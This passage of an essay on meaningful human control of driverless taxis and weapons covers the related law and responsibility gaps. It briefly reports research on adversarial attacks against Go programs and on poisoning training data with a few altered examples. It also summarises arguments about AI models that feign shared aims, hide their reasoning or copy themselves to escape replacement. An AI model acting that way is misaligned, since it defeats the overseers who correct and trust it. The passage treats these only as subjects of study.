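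Nobody in a driverless taxi decides when to brake, so hardly any immediate human reasons are left. People control the taxi almost entirely through distant reasons. Calvert counts designers, regulators and society at large among those who can do this, by updating the system.

Critics of the tracking condition have also objected that the word "reason" is ambiguous. It can mean what moves someone to act or what actually counts in favour of acting. Suppose a taxi company lets its cars drive faster past a school on Saturdays because it believes the building is empty. One Saturday the school holds a fair. A car that tracks the company's motives keeps up its speed, while a car that tracks the reasons that actually count slows down for the children.

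The theory seems to need control to mean responding to good reasons, not just to motives. A person with an addiction acts on a motive, usually a very strong one, but cannot act on the reasons they have to stop. If responding to motives were enough for control, they would have control.

But good reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. The children at the fair give the company, the software's designers, the city and everyone else the same reason to slow the car. If the car slows down, we can't tell from its behaviour which of them is in control of it. On moral theories such as classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are shared in this way. We can then use the tracking condition to judge whether a car responds to what matters, but not to identify who is responsible for it. The best solution is probably to use the tracing condition alone to identify who is responsible. That makes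 it even more important for a driverless taxi to have someone like the manager who knows about the fog.

### Testing for control

Engineers can't build to conditions as abstract as these. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four properties from them, which George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, summarise:

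- The system has a clearly defined "moral operational design domain", which adds social and moral limits to the usual ones of road and weather, and something keeps the system inside it.
- The humans and the system have compatible representations of each other, of their surroundings and of that domain.
- The humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
- Every action of the system links to at least one human who is aware of being responsible.

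George and colleagues then tested how drivers experience the last three. They put 24 people, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from a Dutch university, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h on a two-way rural road and had to overtake slower traffic. Software helped to steer, and in every automated trial it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to prevent the crash.

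The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and software. In *haptic shared control*, both steer at the same time and the driver feels the software's force. In *traded control*, the software steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel, and then the driver steers alone. Each person drove once manually and four times in each mode. After each automated trial they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt responsible for the driving task when I was using the automated vehicle". The researchers compared the ratings with measures such as reaction time and how hard the driver and the software pushed against each other.

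Shared steering worked better on several measures. Drivers reacted to the failure about 1.3 standard deviations faster, used less peak force, intervened more often and kept a longer time margin from the motorcycle. An exploratory analysis suggested that they also felt more in control.

The researchers predicted 15 links between drivers' feelings and behaviour, but the data confirmed only one, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car the more they and the software steered against each other. Another link was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, with slower reactions accompanying higher ratings of control. The software followed a recorded path and took no account of who was driving, so gentle steering alone seems to have made drivers feel understood.

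The study had only 24 participants, all similar, so it could easily have missed real effects, and George and colleagues present it mainly as a trial of their method. They also warn that feeling in control doesn't show that a system meets the conditions for control. For example, their drivers rated their own responsibility fairly highly in both modes after being told that they would need to intervene. Telling people that they are responsible seems to be enough to make them feel responsible, even though it doesn't make them react faster.

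For a driverless taxi, researchers would have to examine people who are nowhere near the car. Calvert describes a scoring method that partly does this by rating how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated vehicle could exercise. Researchers might test a taxi company in a similar way by asking its managers to predict where their cars will fail, then comparing the predictions with what happens.

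### Limits set before release

Wood defends the strongest version of the claim that control can be exercised in advance. He argues that people can meaningfully control even weapons that are "off the loop", which nobody can guide or override after release.

Wood first objects that requiring direct human control over each attack would forbid some weapons armies have used for decades. Human Rights Watch, he notes, has demanded control over individual attacks and not just over operations as a whole. Anti-missile systems often work without a human in or on the loop because they have to react so fast, and some such systems have long been in service. Wood calls this reading of meaningful human control a ban in disguise. Some campaigners build the ban into their definitions. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Human Rights Watch and IHRC, describes fully autonomous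 weapons as ones that would select and engage targets *without* meaningful human control. Under that definition, such a weapon cannot be under meaningful human control, whatever anyone does beforehand.

Wood argues that people control a weapon by narrowing what it can do. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Others concern where and when the weapon is used. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night, when enemy tanks are still operating but farmers are asleep. Users also set the target. For example, they can require several sensors to confirm the target before the weapon fires, or load a list of markings that identify what it must never strike.

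Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks control in the policy loop matters most, even if no human is in the loop at the moment of firing. Soldiers already rely on this kind of control when they lay anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, similarly argues that people may make broad decisions beforehand and leave software to apply them to individual targets. The post also points to a legal duty to suspend an attack if circumstances change, which is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall.

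### The thermostat

Wood accepts much of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account but rejects the tracking condition, using a thermostat as a counterexample. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and it keeps the room at that temperature. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat can't respond to that reason. Yet it is plainly under his control, and the failure is his if he forgets to adjust it.

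He then makes the device smarter, so that it uses machine learning to sense more reliably how warm *he* feels. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room and the colleague suffers. Wood says the thermostat is under his control all day, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning. Weapons are no different in his view, because the law requires the people who use them, not the weapons themselves, to track reasons.

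Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a commander who knowingly misuses a weapon satisfies the tracking condition, because the weapon serves the reasons that the commander acts on. They could answer that, by the same standard, the thermostat tracks Wood's reason for setting it to 72°F. The counterexample succeeds only if tracking concerns the reasons that Wood *ought* to have acted on, which is the reading that the comparison with addiction supports. The thermostat is therefore better evidence that the condition is ambiguous about which reasons count than that it is false.

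The choice between the two views matters to bystanders. For Wood, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. If a system is under control in his sense, we know whom to blame, but bystanders have little assurance that they are safe. Under the more demanding reading of the tracking condition, control includes some protection for them. Wood's reading is probably closer to how people ordinarily talk about tools, but a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis also needs that protection.

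### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood requires users to do more than press the start button. They must understand a system well enough to predict its behavior with reasonable accuracy, and they must know how to limit it. When users meet these conditions, he calls the system *will-extending* because it carries out what they have decided.

A *will-offloading* system leads people to stop deciding. Wood's main example is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. A human approves every strike, but only after seeing the software's recommendation. People tend to think that the software has taken more into account than they could, so they defer to it, and in time they may do little more than press buttons. Wood grants that good design and training can prevent this. Where they don't, the human in the loop has less control than someone who plans a mission carefully and then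 releases a weapon that they can't call back, even though human approval of each strike looks safer. A supervising driver who trusts the car more than their own eyes is in much the same position as the person approving strikes.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci has argued that delegating a task can increase our control. Someone who worked a boiler by hand instead of using a thermostat would be busier, would keep the temperature less steady, and couldn't control it at all while asleep. If control means being able to bring about the result you want, handing over the work can give you more of it. The gain depends on the delegate being reliable and on your still being able to take the task back. A passenger who delegates driving to a good taxi perhaps has more control over arriving safely, but less over what happens if the taxi starts to drive badly.

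### Open roads and learned software

Wood expects his argument to carry over to other fields, with modifications. He quotes the view that solutions acceptable in war, where a lack of control can do great harm, may be at least equally acceptable in fields that are no riskier, such as transport. But streets also differ from battlefields in ways other than their level of risk.

Much of the control Wood describes comes from keeping the weapon away from anything it might hit by mistake. A driverless taxi company can similarly limit its cars to a set area and keep them off the road in snow, and Calvert reports a similar arrangement for weapons, called "boxed autonomy". But taxis have to go where people are, so the company can't wait for pedestrians to leave, as Wood's soldiers wait for the farmers to go home.

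His advice on sensors would also make a car more dangerous. A weapon does nothing until it identifies a target, so requiring several sensors to agree makes it safer for civilians. But a moving car will hit a pedestrian in its path unless it brakes, so it often needs to brake even when in doubt. If it waited for its sensors to agree, it would hit more people. Uber's engineers faced this problem in Tempe, where they left out automatic emergency braking for fear of false alarms.

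In other ways a taxi company has more control than Wood's argument requires. It can recall its cars, which by definition nobody can do with an off-the-loop weapon. A taxi can usually stop when it can't go on, though stopping in the wrong place can also be dangerous. And because the company sends its cars out every day, it can change their limits based on what happened the day before.

Wood's argument is harder to apply to software that learns. He assumes that humans have ultimate control over a system's program, and he says in a note that this rules out systems that go on learning in use. (His smart thermostat seems to conflict with this, since it uses machine learning to get better at interpreting its owner's behavior.) The exclusion would cover a car that adjusted its own driving on the road, but not necessarily one whose software learned from data before release. If the company freezes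 the trained model and changes it only through updates, its cars run the same software that the engineers tested. Each update then amounts to a new deployment, and the company has to find out again what its cars can do.

The behaviour of fixed software can still be hard to predict. Wood compares the unpredictability of AI to that of a grenade, which a soldier controls without being able to predict how its fragments will scatter. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because a soldier knows roughly how far the fragments will fly, while errors in learned software can cluster in situations that nobody thought to test. A company may therefore know its overall crash rate quite precisely and still be unable to say where its cars will fail.

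Wood's argument shows that people can control a system without watching it. But a company running taxis on open roads can control them only as well as it understands how they fail, and much of that knowledge comes from driving. It therefore has least control over a new service or a new version of its software, which is a good reason to start with a few cars in a small area and expand only as its predictions about them prove right.

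### Whether the idea is too vague

Some critics think that all this rests on a phrase with no settled meaning. Liu and Xu write that the phrase has no universally accepted definition, citing the philosopher Scott Robbins, who examines "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately. They add that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. What is to be controlled is also unclear. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, notes in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people have taken the phrase to mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks.

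This criticism of the slogan is fair, because a government could sign up to "meaningful human control" and go on doing whatever it liked. The criticism is weaker against the theories. Wood holds that his thermostat is under meaningful control and that a demanding tracking condition would wrongly imply it is not. Since the two accounts conflict over a clearly described case, they make definite claims, and people can argue about which is right.

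The thresholds remain vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require "sufficient" responsiveness to the "relevant" reasons, and they accept that reasonable people will disagree about both. Wood requires that users can "reasonably" foresee results. But the law routinely uses such words. The British requirement that automated vehicles match "careful and competent" drivers is no more exact until someone spells out the behaviour it covers, as the government's draft principles try to do.

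Regulators could similarly make the idea of control more exact by asking a taxi company what it controls, who controls it and when. A useful answer would name the people who can take the cars off the road, the conditions in which they must do so, and the failures they already know about. A company that couldn't answer would lack meaningful control of its cars under both Wood's account and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's.

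## The argument for keeping a human on watch

A company that limits its cars in advance can guard only against failures it has thought of. People who want a human to keep watching worry about the other failures, and argue that no set of tests covers everything a machine will meet on an open road. Software that learned from data may classify what it meets in ways its makers don't expect, and because every car in a fleet runs the same software, they all make the same mistake. A person who is watching can stop a car without having predicted what would go wrong with it. So until we understand these machines much better, someone should be watching who can stop them.

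A case from July 2026 fits the argument. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly during emergencies (Carrier Management, 2026). The cars were already carrying passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Most adults who saw a street full of smoke and fire engines would know not to drive into it, even if nobody had taught them to avoid smoke.

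Zoox can now test for smoke, but a street may also have hoses across it, a police officer waving traffic the wrong way, a crowd on the pavement and a broken traffic light. Twenty such features, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations. Human drivers haven't practised the combinations either, but they cope by generalising from what they know. How well the software copes therefore depends largely on whether it generalises as people do.

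### How learned software sorts the world

Wheeler doubts that it does. He relies on the experiment in which a network stopped recognising pictures of cars after changes too small for people to see. Engineers can add the altered pictures to the training data, but he suspects that errors would then appear elsewhere. Those errors would be hard to predict, because nobody can easily say why those few pixels made the difference. Wheeler thinks a machine must reliably sort the world into the categories that matter to us ethically before we can give it even the milder kind of autonomy.

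Part of his argument is now out of date. He pointed out that a system from Google's DeepMind had to be trained afresh for each of the 49 Atari games it learned, and he questioned whether such networks could generalise well enough for roads. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

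His point about the carpet has held up better. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, though it played Go badly by ordinary standards. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) then tested several defences for KataGo. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained attackers beat them all.

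These attackers deliberately searched for weaknesses, which doesn't happen in ordinary traffic. Many driverless cars also combine cameras with other sensors, so altering a few pixels would not blind them. The experiments therefore don't show how often a car will misjudge something ordinary, but they do show that a system can perform very well on average and still fail where no competent human would. The smoke recall is better evidence about driving on real roads, because nobody was attacking the cars.

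If this is right, a human watcher can be useful without being a better driver than the software, as long as the person makes different mistakes. Someone who would crash more often than the car might still recognise smoke that the software misses.

### One fault in every car

A human driver who can't cope with smoke endangers one street at a time, and most of the drivers nearby will cope. If a taxi company has twenty driverless cars near a fire, all twenty have the same weakness, and together they may block the fire engines. An average crash rate doesn't reveal this risk, because a fleet's bad days can be rare but severe. The problem also extends beyond smoke. In the same month, the head of the US road-safety agency told developers to fix a clear pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

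Sabotage would spread in the same way. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, who argue against full autonomy, cite studies in which attackers slipped a few altered examples, sometimes fewer than fifty, into a network's training data. The network then misbehaved as the attackers intended but otherwise performed normally. A fleet could build up an excellent safety record before anyone triggered such a flaw.

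Sharing software also has an advantage, because Zoox could repair its whole fleet with one update, and nobody can do that for human drivers. A shared fault may not require a person in every car, either. A safety driver sees what their own car does, but doesn't know that two others made the same mistake across town an hour ago. To catch a shared fault early, a company needs somebody who looks for patterns across the fleet and has the authority to ground it. A safety driver may prevent the first crash, but the added risk from sharing a fault is mostly for the person watching the fleet to manage.

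### What the critics of full autonomy oppose

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an AI agent becomes more dangerous to people as its user hands over more control to it. The paper mostly discusses software built around language models, though its title seems to rule out driverless cars too.

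Mitchell and colleagues' scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths. At the third, it chooses how to use the tools it has, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it. They call only agents at this last level fully autonomous, defining them as agents that can write and execute their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They fear that such freedom would let a system override human control.

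A robotaxi doesn't fit neatly on a scale made for language models, but its closest match is the second-highest level. Engineers determine what the car can do, such as steer, brake and signal, and the software controls which of these it does and when. If the company freezes the trained model before release, the car can't give itself new abilities or remove the procedure for taking it out of service. The prohibition in the paper's title doesn't apply to it.

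The broader claim about ceding control does apply to the London taxi, since removing the driver cedes some control. But Mitchell and colleagues reached that claim by collecting statements about agents from products, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorting the benefits and risks by the values they affect, such as accuracy and safety. From this we can learn what can go wrong and how an early error can set off later ones, but not how often that happens or how it compares with the harm done by the person the machine replaces. The dispute over driverless taxis is mostly about that comparison. Mitchell and colleagues favour "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control, and a company that limits where its cars go and can recall them might well claim to run such a system.

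Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy still more strictly in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They borrow three levels from the engineer Bernard Zeigler, which are unrelated to SAE's levels for cars. A level 1 system achieves objectives that people set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and a level 3 system develops objectives of its own. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

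They mention a scale for vehicles whose top level means that no driver needs to supervise, but they prefer Zeigler's scale because it covers machines that choose their own goals. A robotaxi reaches level 2 at most on Zeigler's scale, because it adapts to traffic but the passenger decides where it goes.

Many of the twelve arguments made by Adewumi and colleagues concern models that pretend to share their developers' aims, hide their reasoning or try to copy themselves to escape replacement. There are reasons to have a person watch a driverless taxi even if it does none of these things. Other arguments apply to cars more directly, including sabotage, people's readiness to trust machines too much, and the risks of automated vehicles that emerge only after they go on sale. Adewumi and colleagues also think it humane to keep people overseeing machines even where full automation would be possible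 and profitable, because it gives workers time to learn new skills. That would be a reason to employ the London driver that is unrelated to safety.

Their evidence of rising risk is less helpful here. They show that press reports of AI incidents stayed below 100 for about seven years and then climbed past 600 after the release of ChatGPT, but they don't adjust for growth in AI users or in press coverage of AI. Their list of failures includes a fatal crash involving Tesla's "full self-driving" feature, but that feature already requires a driver to supervise it.

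Adewumi and colleagues say they do not oppose autonomous AI as such, and they leave developers and others in each field to decide what form oversight should take. They focus on level 3 but make an exception for autonomous weapons, which they consider dangerous enough to need human oversight at level 2. Someone could extend their argument to cars in the same way, based on the harm a car can do rather than any goals of its own, but would need evidence that human monitoring reduces that harm.

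### What the law demands

Legislators have had to be more specific about what a person should do. A law can require someone to watch continuously, require someone to be available when the vehicle needs help, or require neither.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known general duty of human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, avoid relying on it too much, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Someone must therefore be able to step in, but only some settings will require continuous watching.

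Article 14 does not directly require either for cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval laws and applies only a few of its own articles to them. However, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components. For the high-risk systems that Article 14 does cover, an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

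In 2021 Germany changed its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must first reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It then proposes a way to continue and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides, but the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone. The supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle signals, so they must be available but don't have to watch the road constantly.

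British law requires someone to watch the London taxis continuously, but only because Uber and Wayve licensed them as private hire vehicles, as Popa explains. The rule for the driverless route is nearly the opposite. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) excludes any service that needs a safety driver to control or monitor the car. The driving system must be able to do the whole task safely and lawfully without human control or monitoring, and at least as safely as a competent and careful human. A company therefore couldn't qualify by having a person watch the car to make up for inadequate software.

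The British scheme still requires the operator to have people available, but they do not have to be ready to take over the driving at every moment. The operator must detect and respond to problems with the car and its passengers during journeys, even when the car has not signalled for help. Remote staff may only advise the driving system, and assessors examine how quickly and reliably the connection works and what happens if it fails. The operator must also tell emergency services how to stop a car from moving.

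The Department for Transport also treats the people in the control room as a possible source of danger. It asks operators to assess the risk that each role creates, manage staff fatigue and consider criminal record checks. Arguments for human oversight tend to leave out these risks. Someone who can stop any car in a fleet can misuse that power, and so can an intruder who gets into that person's account.

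The legal requirements for driverless services help explain why London's first robotaxi service kept its drivers. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) lists what a driverless passenger service needs: vehicle approval and registration, a special order exempting it from rules it can't meet, official listing as self-driving, and a passenger permit. One such rule, from 1986, forbids leaving a vehicle unattended. The local taxi licensing authority must also consent. With a driver at the wheel, Uber and Wayve could start under the ordinary private hire system.

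The United States has gone further in removing the driver and requires less. NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety agency, exempted Zoox from parts of eight vehicle safety standards. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), the vehicles have no steering wheel or brake pedal because Zoox designed them never to have a human driver. Britain's Department for Transport expects that such designs are unlikely to get British approval under current rules.

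The exemption is much more about the vehicle than about how well it drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes a passage in which NHTSA notes that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver, and that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. The agency could compare the car's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it had no standard for judging whether the software brakes when it should. It is now funding a three-year project to help develop such a standard.

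NHTSA did attach conditions to the exemption. Carrier Management reports that Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep its remote operators in the United States. The agency can change the conditions as it learns how the vehicles behave, and can withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. None of these conditions requires anyone to watch a car or to answer when it needs help, though the one on remote operators implies that Zoox has them. State and local authorities, whose approval Zoox needs before it can charge fares, may require more.

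Critics think regulators should see evidence of safety before they approve such cars. In ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Peter Kurdock of the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complains that Zoox offered promises without data to support them. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, replies in effect that it investigates and orders changes quickly when cars misbehave. This is a form of monitoring, but it takes days or weeks. Removing the steering wheel also makes the decision to go without a human driver harder to reverse, because a company can put safety drivers back in ordinary cars but not in a Zoox, which has no place for a person to drive from.

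### Whether a safe stop can replace watching

Defenders of the German and British arrangements can answer most of the argument for constant human monitoring. A person monitoring the car has to notice that something is wrong, make the car safe and decide what to do next. A car that stops when it is unsure can do the first two sooner than a person could, and a remote operator can then decide what to do next without hurrying. On this view, constant human monitoring adds expense and very little safety.

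But the answer works only if the car is unsure. A car that can't detect smoke won't stop for it or call anyone. The network that failed to recognise altered pictures of cars didn't flag them for a person to check either. A person who waits for the vehicle's request will never hear about the mistakes it doesn't detect, which are the ones that worried Wheeler.

How quickly a failure develops also matters. If a taxi drives slowly into a closed street, a passenger, a police officer or an employee who notices its odd route on a map can still raise the alarm. If it fails to see a pedestrian two seconds ahead, only someone already watching the road has any chance of helping, and even that person may have stopped paying attention after months of uneventful trips. The case for constant monitoring therefore depends on silent failures that leave enough time for an attentive person to step in, but not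 for anyone else.

It takes data to know how common these are. For every serious incident, investigators could record whether the car had begun to stop or asked for help beforehand. For the silent failures, they could use the logs of cars that still have safety drivers. Each time a driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise, and count the crashes that drivers prevented and those they caused. A better test would be to run the same software on the same roads with and without a driver, which would be possible in London if Uber and Wayve later go driverless. The count should include harm from the safe stops, such as a blocked ambulance.

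If drivers caught many silent failures, a good average crash record would not justify removing them, because the record might be even better with them there. If they caught hardly any, or caused as many crashes as they prevented, availability and a safe stop would be enough. American crash reports can't yet settle this. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by ABC News, most companies don't report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates, and there is no clear standard for which incidents they must report.

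## The objection that nobody answers for the harm

Even if data showed that safety drivers prevent hardly any crashes, some people would still object to a car driving with nobody watching, because there may be nobody to hold responsible when it hits someone. Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a side street at dusk, detects a woman crossing too late, and breaks her hip. The company had tested its cars carefully, the engineers had no reason to expect this mistake, and the passenger was reading. The woman wants to know who is to blame for her injury, but perhaps nobody is.

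Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a harm that it seems someone should answer for, even though we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. A lower crash rate doesn't remove the objection, because even if the fleet injured only one person a year, that person could still raise it.

### Control, foresight and the learning machine

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described the problem for learning machines in general, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, their argument runs as follows:

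1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine has that control and foresight over everything it does.
3. The machine can't be responsible for what it does either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias supports the first premise with examples. If you burn a candle in the normal way and your house catches fire, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because no user expects a candle to explode. With a more complicated machine, operators learn what to expect from the manual, so control and responsibility pass from the maker to them. Sometimes nobody has control. Suppose a technician is steering a Mars rover from Earth, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a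 hole during a sandstorm, neither the technician nor anyone else is to blame, and society absorbs the loss.

For the second premise, Matthias traces how programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and fix any mistake in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it from outside. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to control, because it learns by trial and error and is bound to make errors. Matthias's example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented that wait. Matthias thinks we can't do without such machines, so he wants morality and law to adapt to them.

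Sparrow draws the harsher conclusion that using autonomous weapons is unethical, because he thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone can answer for their deaths. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they no more control a machine that learns from experience than parents control their grown-up children. The officer who sent the aircraft didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but don't understand enough to answer for what they do.

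The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the third premise by considering future robots that act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them. Even if such robots could be punished, a robotaxi has no values to revise, and scrapping it would punish only its owner.

### How well the argument fits a taxi

Matthias's lift keeps learning after the manufacturer has installed it, but if the company froze the taxi's model before release, the car that hit the woman had learned nothing new on the street. The engineers still couldn't foresee this particular mistake, but they could foresee roughly how often the cars would make mistakes. Matthias dismisses this reply in a footnote, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. That seems too quick, because a company that expects its cars to injure about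 three people a year, and sends them out anyway, has made a decision it can answer for.

Sparrow's argument requires a machine that really chooses its own targets. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, he accepts that it may be like long-range artillery, whose users know a shell may land in the wrong place and are responsible if it does. A robotaxi has no ends of its own, so by this reasoning the company that sends it out is responsible for the harm it causes. Ten years later, Sparrow and Howard argued for banning human driving once machines are safer, which suggests that Sparrow did not find it intolerable for cars to crash with nobody responsible.

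The first premise also leaves open *when* a person must have control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, uses the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control at that moment, but most people would still hold them responsible because they knew they might have a seizure and accepted that risk by driving. The chapter applies this reasoning to driverless cars and names the occupant as the most obvious culprit, since anyone who uses such a car knows, or ought to know, that it could hit a cyclist.

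The example of the driver with epilepsy is a good one, but the passenger in a driverless taxi is the wrong person to blame. We blame the driver for taking an unreasonable risk when there were safer ways to travel. If the driverless taxi is safer than one with a human driver, its passenger has chosen the safer way. The passenger also cannot find out what the company knows about how well its cars detect things at dusk. The company has that knowledge, decides where the cars go, and makes money from the trips, so the reason for blaming the driver applies much better to the company.

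Even then, knowingly taking a risk isn't always wrong. If the risk was reasonable, the company owes the woman an explanation and probably money, but it's hard to say what anyone there should feel guilty about. The chapter claims only that a lack of control needn't create a responsibility gap, and grants that one may arise when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### Paying, punishing and blaming

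So far "responsible" has covered three things, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. *Liability to pay* is a duty to compensate someone for a loss. *Criminal guilt* is what a court establishes before it punishes. *Moral blame* is what a person deserves for acting badly, whatever a court decides. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, some rules on liability require only a causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the capacity to have acted differently. A taxi company can therefore owe the woman money although nobody committed a crime. A manager who used a sloppy test might deserve blame without having broken any law.

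In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher thinks the problem of compensating victims is fairly easy to solve. Negligence usually requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, which may not be true when learned software causes it. But legislators can drop that requirement and make the company pay whether or not it was at fault, which lawyers call *strict liability*, or they can set up a fund for victims.

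Danaher's concern is punishment. People who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it, even when punishing leaves them worse off. In experiments that Danaher reviews, some people who said they favoured deterrence still punished according to desert. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. The robots can't deserve punishment, and the engineers mostly won't either, because they neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored it. Each member of a large team may bear a little blame, but far too little to be proportionate to a death. Danaher calls the result a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

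Danaher doesn't offer this as a reason to ban robots, and it would be a weak one. He concedes that if only those who deserve punishment should be punished, and nobody deserves it, then punishing nobody is not an injustice. The woman's anger is natural, but it isn't evidence that anyone deserves it.

Her anger still matters to a government, because she may blame the wrong person. Danaher expects people to look for scapegoats, and perhaps to lose trust in courts that can't identify a culprit. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in revenge. Danaher also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, who could use such cases to argue for a criminal law that aims at reducing harm. Companies might exploit the desire to blame someone. One study he cites found that people blamed a delivery robot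 more when it had more autonomy, and another found that they held robots more responsible the more human they looked. A manufacturer could therefore design a machine to draw blame away from the company, such as a taxi that apologises in a warm voice.

### Sharing the cost

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin look for an answer that doesn't accuse anyone falsely. They consider holding manufacturers mainly liable, but worry that this could stop the companies from developing cars that save lives. Protecting manufacturers completely would be bad too, since they would lose a reason to make small improvements in safety. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think blaming users who fail to step in is legitimate only if those users have a real chance of preventing the crash. If people typically can't react in time, a state that convicts them of causing a death by inattention is telling the public something untrue about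 them, which amounts to defamation.

Simply using the car still imposes a small risk on others. Every user imposes a similar risk, and it is mostly luck whose car hits someone. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore suggest that users could share the cost of all such crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps adjusted for miles driven. Users would be financially but not criminally responsible, and the payment would not imply that they did anything wrong.

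This works well for compensation. For taxis, it would make more sense for the company to pay the premium and pass the cost on in fares, because the company owns the cars and decides how many miles they drive. The premium should also depend on each company's crash record. If every company paid the same rate per mile, careful companies would help pay for careless companies' crashes. But insurance is designed to pay the woman's hospital bill without deciding who was to blame, so she may still want somebody to explain to her what happened.

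### The people behind the car

The philosopher Sven Nyholm denies that a driverless car acts on its own in the first place. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, sets out his view. People set the car's goals, supervise it, and can stop or update it, so its driving is a collaboration in which a human being is in charge. To find the people most responsible, Nyholm asks:

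- who supervises or controls the vehicle
- who can start it, take it over or stop it
- whose preferences about driving style it follows
- who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road
- who understands how it works.

For the taxi that hit the woman, the answer to nearly every question is the company. The passenger can start a trip and perhaps end it early. The company decides how the cars drive, can update or withdraw the whole fleet, and has the cars' recordings. Its engineers also understand the cars as well as anyone does.

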